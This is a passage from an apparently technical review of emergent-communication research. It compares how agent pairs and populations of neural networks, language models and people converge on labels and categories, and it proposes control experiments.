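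Networks with no deliberate bias mostly talked about colour, although the three attributes were equally varied and equally useful, so the preference came from the network. Ohmer and colleagues suspect that this is because the networks get colour directly from the red, green and blue values of each pixel. Someone who trained many such pairs might wrongly conclude that colour is the natural way to divide these objects. The theory of natural latents, discussed earlier, gave no reason for agents to group objects by one independent attribute over another. The network's preference for colour is such a reason, and it would be the same in every run that uses the same vision network.

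The sender's bias mattered more than the receiver's. When only the sender had a bias, the messages were similar to those of pairs in which both had it. When only the receiver did, the messages differed about twice as much. Communication also moved the receiver's vision towards its sender's bias in runs where the vision networks kept learning during the game. Partners may therefore perceive alike because they have communicated, and their similarity doesn't show whether agents in another run perceive the same way.

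### Partners that lose touch with the images

Agents don't always use the structure in their world. Photographs have far more regularities than Ohmer's artificial objects, but the agents that Bouchacourt and Baroni trained on photographs discarded most of these regularities. Partners' representations correlated at 0.98 with each other but at 0.33 with the images.

The four runs that failed to learn the game show that communication caused the drift. In those runs, partners' representations correlated at only 0.39 with each other but stayed closer to the images, at 0.58 for the sender and 0.42 for the receiver. In the successful runs, some similar images became dissimilar, and vice versa. The similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 in the input to −0.27 in the sender's representation, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94.

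In the game, the sender saw both the target and the distractor, so a symbol could mean something like "the brighter of the two". When Bouchacourt and Baroni showed the sender a pair of random-noise images and swapped which one was the target, its most likely symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The agents apparently compared the two images rather than naming what was in either.

Bouchacourt and Baroni tried to encourage more general meanings by showing the two agents different photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two different beavers. Only 19 of 100 runs succeeded, and in those the agents' representations still correlated at 0.90 with each other and at about 0.4 with the images.

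Kouwenhoven and colleagues prevented the drift by adding a penalty to the training objective:

penalty = (1 − r_SL) + (1 − r_SI) + (1 − r_LI)

Each r is a correlation between two sets of similarities, where S stands for the sender, L for the listener and I for the images. The first term alone would not help, since both agents could drift away from the images together. With all three terms, the agents' representations stayed close to the images and the agents succeeded just as often in this game. The reward alone gave them no reason to stay close. The penalty should also make separate runs more alike, since it ties all of them to the same image features, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues did not compare the protocols of different runs.

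### Seven vision networks and one protocol

In all these experiments on pictures, the runs in each condition used the same vision network. A protocol shared by very different networks would be better evidence that the categories come from the world. *Referential communication in heterogeneous communities of pre-trained visual deep networks* (Mahaut, Franzon and colleagues, 2023, since revised) tested seven pre-trained networks. Four were convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, and three were transformers, which relate all parts of an image to one another. Most had learned to classify the same collection of photographs, ImageNet, but one had learned from a different collection and another had learned without labels.

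The researchers froze each vision network and trained only a small communication layer on top of it. The sender saw the target and sent a message of 16 or 64 numbers. The receiver had to find the target among 64 photographs, so guessing would succeed 1.6% of the time. Because the messages were made of numbers rather than symbols, the whole system could learn by passing the receiver's error back to the sender.

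The following success rates are for messages of 64 numbers:

| Agents | New photographs of familiar kinds | Kinds absent from ImageNet | Photographs of faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with the same vision network | 98.6% | 94.8% | 98.1% |
| Pairs with different vision networks | 99.2% | 82.2% | 48.1% |
| All seven networks trained together | 98.2% | 72.2% | 38.3% |

Pairs with different networks could communicate almost perfectly about familiar kinds of object. They did worse than matched pairs on unfamiliar kinds, such as trees and professions, and the gap was largest for faces. Telling faces apart requires fine detail, and two copies of the same network extract the same details. Different networks have to rely on the features they share, which are probably coarser. Matched pairs therefore succeed partly because their vision is identical, though the results for familiar objects don't show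 this.

Mahaut and colleagues also tested whether their agents could communicate about random noise, as Bouchacourt and Baroni's agents did. Mahaut's agents did no better than chance. Part of the reason may be that the sender saw only the target and had no second image to compare it with.

All the pairings did worse when the agents sent symbols instead of lists of numbers. When each message was one of 256 symbols, matched pairs succeeded in 78% of rounds, mixed pairs in 71% and the population in 62%.

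A newcomer could learn an existing protocol quickly. Mahaut and colleagues froze the communication layers of a trained pair or population and added an agent with a different vision network, which had to learn to send or receive the existing messages. With messages of 64 numbers, every newcomer reached at least 90%. Four further networks, not involved in developing the protocol, exceeded 95% after a single pass through the training images. In an earlier, shorter version of the study with six networks, newcomers exceeded 85% in the first pass.

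A new sender learns by adjusting a single small layer, with between 6,000 and 264,000 parameters, on top of a frozen vision network with more than 20 million. Such a layer can reproduce another network's messages, which means that the two vision networks contain much the same information in an accessible form. This fits the Platonic representation hypothesis. But most of these networks learned from the same photographs with the same labels, so their similarity may come from their common training as much as from the world in general. The network trained on a different collection was the slowest to learn, and took 29 passes even when paired with a copy of itself.

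### Learning together and converging apart

The high scores of mixed pairs are self-play scores. They show that networks with different designs can learn a common protocol together, but not that each would arrive at the same protocol separately.

Mahaut and colleagues gave two senders the same photograph and measured how far apart their messages were. Senders trained in the same population sent very similar messages. Senders from separately trained pairs sent messages about as far apart as messages for two different photographs, so they had no detectable protocol in common.

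This comparison could miss a correspondence between two protocols that arrange the photographs in the same way but in different coordinates. As a possible next step, Mahaut and colleagues mention describing each photograph by its similarity to a set of reference photographs, the approach that let separately trained image autoencoders work together.

The researchers also tested categories more directly. They sorted the photographs into clusters using each vision network's representations, with no communication training, and used the cluster as the message. When both agents had the same network, this worked in 50% of rounds. When the networks differed, success was barely above chance, even though the researchers tried several ways of matching one network's clusters to the other's. So similar representations did not produce similar categories here. This may be partly due to the clustering algorithm,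 which forms about a thousand clusters and can easily draw the boundaries differently each time it runs.

A common design does not guarantee agreement either. Marincat's teams all used copies of one small language model on the same task, but teams that started from different weights could not use each other's vectors. Similarity seems to help more among much larger models that can already use human language. *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (Carmeli, Paradise and colleagues, 2026) found that two copies of one model usually understood each other better than two different models did when sender and receiver each made up a code for the same images separately.

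Training together can also hide differences in perception, because a shared reward pushes both agents to compensate for them. In Mahaut and colleagues' experiments, pairs whose vision networks were more alike did not learn significantly faster or better. Ochiai, Nagano and Taniguchi (2026), in *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning*, removed the shared reward, and the differences mattered. Their agents take turns proposing captions, made of tokens with no initial meaning, for the same photograph. Each agent gets its own cropped or mirrored copy. The listener compares the proposal, c*, with its own caption, c, and adopts the proposal with probability

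min(1, p(listener's view | c*) / p(listener's view | c))

If the proposal fits the listener's view better than the listener's own caption does, the listener always adopts it. If it fits half as well, the listener adopts it half the time. The listener then trains on whichever caption it chose.

Ochiai and colleagues compared three pairings of frozen vision networks: two identical ones, a larger and a smaller one of the same family, and two from different families. Every measure of agreement between the agents fell as their vision became less alike. With moderately different vision, the agents shared fewer captions, but those captions were as specific as before. With very different vision, the shared captions were fewer and vaguer, and suited one agent's vision better than the other's.

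They also ran a version in which listeners never accepted a proposal, so each agent learned only from its own captions. This is close to training the agents separately in the same world. These agents' captions were less alike than those of agents that communicated, so the shared world alone did not account for all of the agreement.

### A sender that hears and a receiver that sees

Two agents differ even more if one gets sounds and the other gets images. In *Learning to Communicate Across Modalities*, Pitzer and Mihai (2026) trained a sender that heard a sound with a receiver that had to find the matching image, such as a dog for a bark. There were six kinds of object. The sender sent a string of bits, and the receiver could either reply with its own bits or stop and guess. For comparison, Pitzer and Mihai trained a second system in which both agents got sounds.

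The difference in senses reduced success even between partners that trained together. With 50-bit strings, the mixed system succeeded 85% of the time and the sound-only system 87%. With 5-bit strings, the mixed system fell to 70% while the sound-only system stayed at 87%, so the mixed system evidently needed longer messages. The sender's messages also still reflected the pitch of the sound, which was useless to a receiver that saw only images. This agrees with Ohmer and colleagues' finding that the sender's perception has the stronger influence on the protocol.

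Pitzer and Mihai then took the sender from the mixed system and paired it with the receiver from the sound-only system. The two had never met. After measuring their success, they continued training on the new pairing, and they checked how well the sender could still communicate with its old partner:

| Epochs of further training | 0 | 2 | 15 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success with the new receiver, which hears | 9.2% | 53.3% | 75.4% | 79.6% | 84.2% |
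| Success with the old receiver, which sees | 82.5% | 82.0% | 77.7% | 76.3% | 71.2% |

The strangers failed completely at first, but after two epochs (passes through the training data) they succeeded in more than half the rounds. The old partnership did slightly worse at first, and 11 points worse after 100 epochs. After 15 epochs, success with the new receiver rose sharply once the two had exchanged one message. Pitzer and Mihai suggest that the sender may use the receiver's first reply to recognise its partner and adjust its code.

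They take the initial failure as evidence that systems trained in different perceptual worlds cannot communicate directly, but the same failure would be expected even if perception played no part. The sender and its new receiver both hear sounds, but they have not trained together. By the permutation argument, that alone is enough for such pairs to score at chance on average. Guessing among six kinds of object succeeds 17% of the time, and a single pair with mismatched codes can easily score below that, as this one did.

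Pitzer and Mihai did not pair agents from two systems that had the same senses and differed only in their seed. Without that control, the 9.2% cannot be attributed to perception. An experimenter could easily add it by training two sound-only systems from different seeds, exchanging their receivers, and continuing training for the same numbers of epochs. If the new pairs also began at chance and recovered at the same speed, the sender's earlier training with an agent that sees would have made no difference. If they began higher or recovered faster, the gap would measure the effect of having learned to communicate with an agent that has a different sense.

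## Do larger populations converge with one another?

Earlier experiments found that a language shared by a whole group needs more than two agents, but they tested agreement only within a group. Two groups with no contact could each agree perfectly among themselves and still have languages with nothing in common. The clearest evidence that isolated groups can grow more alike as each gets larger comes from experiments on people.

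### The Grouping Game

In *Experimental evidence for scale-induced category convergence across populations*, Guilbeault, Baronchelli and Centola (2021) recruited 1,480 people online to name unfamiliar shapes. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. The shapes formed a continuum of 1,500 steps with no obvious breaks. The researchers randomly assigned people to 80 pairs and to networks of 6, 8, 24 or 50 people, with 15 networks of each size. Nobody belonged to more than one group, so each group was a separate run.

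A round of the game goes like this:

1. The program matches two members of the same group and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. Both see the same three shapes in different orders. Only the speaker's screen highlights one of them.
3. The speaker types a label of up to six characters.
4. The hearer picks a shape. If it is the right one, both earn 10 cents. If not, both lose 1 cent.

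Everyone played at least 100 rounds and never saw the same shape twice, so a label could be reused only if it covered a range of shapes. Players did not know how large their group was. They invented nearly 5,000 labels, but only three to five became widely successful in each group.

Guilbeault and colleagues compared vocabularies with the Jaccard index, which is the number of labels that both groups use divided by the number that at least one of them uses. If one group uses "crab", "bunny" and "boat" and another uses "crab", "bunny" and "hat", they share two of the four labels, so the index is 50%.

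The index averaged 6% between separate pairs, 35% between networks of 24 and 50% between networks of 50. For two vocabularies of equal size, an index of 50% means they share two-thirds of their labels, and an index of 6% means they share about one-ninth.

Less direct evidence suggests that networks of 50 also divided the continuum in similar places, while pairs did not. A statistical test found clear differences among the 80 pairs and none among the 15 large networks, but a test on 15 groups can easily miss moderate differences.

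### How size filters out rare labels

This result is surprising because a larger group contains more varied people, who propose more labels. Guilbeault and colleagues explain it by critical mass, the share of a group that must use a label before the rest adopt it. They count a label as reaching critical mass when at least 25% of the group come up with it independently.

Suppose that 40% of people would call a certain shape "crab", and that the other 60% are spread evenly over twelve rare labels, each with 5%. In a group of N people, the number who think of a label with probability p follows the binomial distribution:

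P(k people) = N! / (k! (N − k)!) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

In a pair, one person is half the group, so any label either person proposes reaches the threshold. In a group of 50, a label needs 13 people to reach it.

| Group size | People needed | Chance that "crab" reaches 25% | Chance that a given rare label does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 64% | 9.8% |
| 6 | 2 | 77% | 3.3% |
| 24 | 6 | 96% | 0.1% |
| 50 | 13 | 98.7% | less than one in a million |

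If pairs settle disagreements over labels by chance, a pair will adopt "crab" 40% of the time and each rare label 5% of the time. Two pairs will then choose the same label 19% of the time (0.4² + 12 × 0.05²). In groups of 50, "crab" is almost always the only label above the threshold, so two such groups will both adopt it about 97% of the time (0.987²).

The experiment fits this account. Many participants came up with "crab" and "bunny" independently, while most labels occurred to only a few people. Pairs often tried "crab" but did not adopt it. Giving pairs more rounds entrenched the labels they already had and did not make different pairs' labels more alike.

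The argument works only if the threshold is below 40%, because the share of members who think of "crab" gets closer to 40% as a group grows. With a threshold of 45%, "crab" would reach critical mass in 23% of groups of 50 but in fewer than 0.1% of groups of 1,000. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reviews research in which the critical mass depended on features of the population and on the structure of group encounters. Larger populations therefore need not converge with one another in every setting.

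### When "sumo" displaced "crab"

"Crab" might have spread because it described the shapes best. To test this, Guilbeault and colleagues ran six more networks of 24 people, in which 37% of the members (about nine) were confederates working for the researchers and used a set of rare labels. For example, they called shapes "sumo" in the part of the continuum where earlier groups had mostly said "crab".

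Someone in each of the six networks proposed "crab", but all six adopted "sumo" instead, along with the confederates' labels for the other parts of the continuum. Their vocabularies had an average Jaccard index of 58%, compared with 35% for networks of 24 without confederates.

Convergence therefore depended on how often people used a label, not on how well it fit the shapes. This weakens the idea that large groups agree because they discover the natural way to describe the shapes. But the confederates used "sumo" for the same range of shapes that "crab" had covered. The experiment showed that a minority can change the labels but left open whether it could also move the boundaries between categories.

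Many people independently thought of "crab" because they shared a language, had similar eyes and knew something about crabs. Large groups from one culture might reliably settle on one label, and large groups from another culture on a different one. By this account, a larger group's choice is easier to predict from its members' initial tendencies, so separate groups will agree only if they start with similar tendencies.

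Agents that invent protocols from free symbols share no such tendencies. Suppose 50 untrained networks each have a random initial preference among 100 symbols for naming a cat. No symbol is likely to come close to 25%, so chance events in training will determine which one the population adopts. Two such populations would choose the same symbol one time in 100, just as two pairs would. For larger populations to converge, something must make certain messages more likely in all of them from the start.

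### Groups of agents that draw

Sketches meet this condition, because some drawings resemble their targets more than others do. In Kim's game, the sender sees an image and draws 20 straight strokes, which a program turns into a picture. The receiver sees this picture and picks from ten candidate images, one of each kind. The sender's image and the matching candidate are different images of the same kind, such as two handwritten 3s, so the sketch has to convey the kind rather than one particular image. Every agent learns both to draw and to interpret sketches.

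Kim used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Group sizes doubled from one agent, which played with itself, to 256 agents for MNIST and 64 for CIFAR-10, and 16 groups of each size trained separately. Each group trained until it reached a fixed success rate among its own members, so that differences in skill would not distort the comparison.

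Senders then drew for receivers from the other 15 groups. Kim calls their success rate zero-shot mutual intelligibility:

| Images | Chance | Groups of one | Largest groups | Level inside a group when training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 10% | 22.9% | 89.8% (256 agents) | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 10% | 15.7% | 46.0% (64 agents) | 60% |

As the groups grew, scores between them rose from 15% to 94% for digits and from 11% to 72% for photographs, on a scale where 0% is chance and 100% is the level within a group. The median score between the largest digit groups was 97.4%, well above the mean, so most groups understood each other almost perfectly but some did much worse.

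Kim tested whether something other than group size could explain the rise. Enlarging a lone agent's networks more than fourfold made no systematic difference. The rise persisted with fewer or more strokes, with five candidates instead of ten, and with higher or lower stopping levels. It also appeared with photographs of faces, where sender and receiver saw the same image.

As groups grew, members of the same group drew the same image in more varied ways, while sketches from different groups became more alike. In a large group, an agent must draw for many receivers and interpret many senders, so a habit shared with one partner is of little use with the others.

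The amount of training needed supports this explanation. A group of 256 agents has four times as many sender-receiver pairs as a group of 128, but needed only about twice as much training. If the agents had learned a separate code for each partner, the training needed should have risen faster than the number of agents.

When Kim trained many senders with a single receiver, or many receivers with a single sender, success between groups still rose with the number of partners, but far more slowly than when both roles had many agents. Kim suggests that the other agents in each group adapt to the quirks of its lone sender or receiver, which keeps the groups' protocols different.

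Kim also measured how closely the sketches resembled their targets. As a reference, separate senders learned to draw without a receiver, trained only to make sketches that an image-recognition network would represent in the same way as the target. The agents' sketches moved closer to these reference drawings as groups grew, and agents with closer sketches did better with strangers (correlations between distance and success ranged from −0.50 to −0.74).

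Kim concludes that larger groups do better with strangers because their sketches look more like what they depict. The correlations cannot establish this, because they pool agents from groups of all sizes and would also appear if size improved resemblance and success separately. Even the largest groups' sketches looked highly abstract to people. Every group used the same network design, drawing program and images, so similarities among the sketches may partly reflect how these networks process images.

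### Symbolic games with more agents

Before Kim's work, researchers had studied population size mainly in games with symbols, and size alone had brought little. Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, trained up to 50 senders and 50 receivers together. A sender described a photograph in ten symbols from a vocabulary of 20, and the receiver had to find it among 1,024 candidates. The researchers ran ten seeds for each setting and tested the agents on new photographs:

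| Training | Faces | ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| One pair, average of ten seeds | 89.0% | 96.1% |
| One pair, best of ten seeds | 90.7% | 97.6% |
| 10 pairs together | 91.1% | 95.8% |
| 50 pairs together | 90.7% | 95.3% |
| 50 pairs together, with imitation | 92.8% | 96.7% |

Training 50 pairs together helped slightly on faces and hurt slightly on the ImageNet photographs. In both cases, one could have done about as well or better with the same amount of computation by training ten pairs separately and keeping the best. The population became more useful when its senders periodically copied the most successful sender, and letting the receivers vote on an answer added a little more.

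These scores measure success with new pictures, and no sender was tested with a receiver from another population. The researchers did test single pairs trained on ImageNet on faces, without further training. Two separately trained pairs whose ImageNet scores differed by only 0.23 points scored 27.9% and 68.5% on faces, so their protocols were probably quite different.

The paper *On the role of population heterogeneity in emergent communication* includes a measure of how alike the senders are:

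synchronisation = 1 − the average of D(i, j) over all pairs of senders i and j in the population

Here D(i, j) is the distance between the messages that senders i and j use for the same object, averaged over objects. The distance is the smallest number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn one message into the other. A synchronisation of 1 means that all senders use the same message for each object.

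With six seeds at each size, larger populations were no better synchronised than smaller ones, and their scores varied just as much from seed to seed. The researchers then gave each agent its own probability of updating its weights after a game, so that the agents learned at different speeds. With this change, increasing the number of senders from 2 to 20 raised synchronisation to nearly its maximum and cut its standard deviation across seeds to a tenth.

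The smaller spread means that separate populations reached similar scores, not necessarily similar protocols. Two populations could each have a synchronisation of 1 and no message in common. The researchers measured synchronisation only within populations, so their results do not show whether populations converged with one another.

### Why extra partners changed so little

Michel, Rita and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Populations in Multi-Agent Communication*, showed mathematically why size could make so little difference. In a standard population, every receiver trains with every sender. The best a receiver can do with a message m is to work out how likely each object x is, given the senders' average behaviour:

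probability of x given m = π̄(m | x) p(x) / Σ π̄(m | y) p(y), summed over all objects y

Here π̄(m | x) is the probability of sending m for x, averaged over all senders, and p(x) is how often x comes up. Every receiver therefore aims for the same interpretation. Together, the senders earn what a single sender would earn by mixing all their codes. This objective has the same form for two agents as for a hundred.

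It also gives the senders little reason to agree. Suppose Ann uses message a for cats and b for dogs, while Bob uses c for cats and d for dogs. Receivers can learn all four messages, and everyone will score perfectly. This is easy when there are far more messages than objects, as there were in these games.

Michel and colleagues proposed a change called partitioning, in which each agent's receiver trains only on messages from that agent's own sender. The sender still earns rewards when neighbours' receivers understand it. Ann's receiver thus learns only Ann's code, so Bob's sender can earn rewards from it only by using messages that Ann would use. With partitioning, the objective has a separate term for how well neighbours understand each other.

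They tested partitioning on 20 agents in a ring, where each agent trained only with itself and its two neighbours. Afterwards they paired agents that had never trained together:

| Training | Photographs, training partners | Photographs, new partners | Objects with attributes, training partners | Objects with attributes, new partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 97.1% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 7.8% |
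| Partitioned | 99.8% | 96.2% | 99.8% | 40.4% |

The 96.2% resembles zero-shot communication, but the new partners came from the same ring, where a convention could spread between any two agents through a chain of neighbours. By the permutation argument, agents from two separately trained rings should still do no better than chance on average.

A protocol can also vary within one population. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trained 15 foraging agents in a ring, each with its two neighbours and with a copy of itself. The farther apart two agents were, the less similar their messages became and the less often they succeeded together. In fully connected groups, messages became much more similar when the group grew from two agents to three, a gain that came from the arrangement of partners, and adding more agents made little difference.

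### A thousand agents with one vocabulary

*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila et al., 2026) studied much larger populations. Its agents both spoke and listened, using one of 100 symbols to pick out an object in a scene. After each round, the listener also learned to say what it had just heard. The study measured conventionality, the probability that two members of a population use the same symbol for the same scene.

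On a set of photographs, populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents succeeded in 99.0%, 97.4% and 95.9% of rounds. Their conventionality was 91.2%, 91.6% and 92.0%, so population size hardly affected agreement. The design of the agents affected it much more. When half of a population of ten only spoke and the other half only listened, the agents still succeeded in 97.9% of rounds, but conventionality was 1.6%. The listeners had learned each speaker's private vocabulary, as Ann and Bob's listeners could.

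Toquebiau and colleagues did not pair agents from different populations. By the permutation argument, such agents should use the same symbol for a scene only about one time in 100.

Adding a new agent to a population tests whether its convention survives a change of membership. Toquebiau and colleagues added a new listener to populations of 100 agents. The listener needed about 10,000 interactions to learn the language of populations that had trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 where imitation had been strongest. The more conventional languages had fewer symbols to learn.

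Stengel-Eskin and colleagues replaced one member of each language-model team after 14 rounds. The replacements did better on average when they could see more of the team's history, but their performance varied widely.

Turnover of this kind favours protocols that are easy to learn, and if separate populations all drop their hard-to-learn features, their protocols may become similar in structure. But newcomers learn the symbols of the population they join, so turnover does not push two isolated populations towards the same symbols.

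### Language models that settle on a word

Populations of language models are more like Guilbeault's participants, because their members already prefer some words to others. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) studied a naming game with two words. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each pick a word. They gain points if the words match and lose points if they differ, and each agent remembers its recent rounds. All agents in a population are copies of one model. To simulate thousands of agents with less computation, the researchers recorded how likely the model was to choose each word for every possible memory, then sampled from those probabilities.

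Larger populations settled on the same word more reliably. For one pair of words, the share of GPT-4o populations that chose the favoured word rose from 62.6% to 72.0%, 98.1% and then 100% as population size increased. Two separate populations would therefore choose the same word 53%, 60%, 96% and 100% of the time. The size needed for complete agreement varied from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. For two word pairs, however, large populations of Llama 3.1 often failed to settle on either word.

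Different models, however, could converge on different words. Choosing between "her" and "his", populations of the Qwen and Phi models settled on "her", while populations of GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", even though single agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences. A larger population therefore leads copies of one model to agree, but it can also make two different models more certain to disagree.

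Some of these populations settled on the word that their members had initially favoured less. Llama agents, for example, initially preferred one word of a pair, but populations of six or more favoured the other. What an agent does after a few successes and failures can matter more than its first choice, so polling the members beforehand does not always predict the outcome.

Some critics attribute conventions in such populations to data leakage, meaning that the models only repeat patterns from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that populations favoured certain words even when individual agents had no initial preference. Either way, copies of one model share the same training, which gives separate populations a common starting point.

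The critical mass also differs between models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports estimates for seven of twelve models, and none of the estimates fell in the human range of 21% to 25%. A calculation based on the human threshold therefore cannot predict when populations of a given model will converge.

### Is it the size or the picture-like channel?

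Kim varied group size only for agents that draw, and the symbolic studies varied size without pairing agents from separate populations. No experiment has yet tested whether group size affects communication between separate populations that use symbols. If Kim's agents sent free symbols, then by symmetry agents from different groups should succeed in about 10% of rounds at every group size, so size alone cannot produce understanding between groups. Drawing alone is not enough either, since lone agents trained to draw reached only 22.9% success on digits with agents they had not trained with.

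The combination evidently works, but training in a large group may be only one way to get agents to draw likenesses. One could test this by training lone agents with an additional reward for sketches that resemble the target. Kim notes that Mihai and Hare added such a reward in 2021. If these agents understood strangers as well as agents from groups of 256 do, group size would matter only because it makes sketches look more like their targets. If they did worse, large groups would have to provide something else, such as receivers that can interpret many drawing styles.

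A second experiment would have agents draw as before but remove the resemblance between sketches and candidates. Before the receiver sees a sketch, a program could rearrange its pixels according to one fixed pattern, the same for every group. The sketch would carry as much information as before, but it would no longer look like any of the candidates. If success between groups still rose with population size, some shared bias other than resemblance would have to be responsible. The networks rely on local patterns, so scrambled sketches may be hard for them to interpret, and the experimenter would first have to confirm that agents still succeed within their own groups.

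Penalizing some messages more than others allows a similar test with symbols, because it gives every population the same reason to prefer certain messages. If population size amplifies any shared bias, large populations should agree on the codes for rare meanings, which small populations do not order reliably.

All these tests concern labels. In Kim's games with digits and objects, the ten classes were fixed in advance, so the groups only had to agree on how to draw each one. To test whether larger populations also form more similar categories, an experimenter could give agents a continuum with no preset classes, like the one in the Grouping Game, and more shapes than messages. Measuring cross-play after the best relabelling at each population size would then show whether the category boundaries converge even where the symbols do not.
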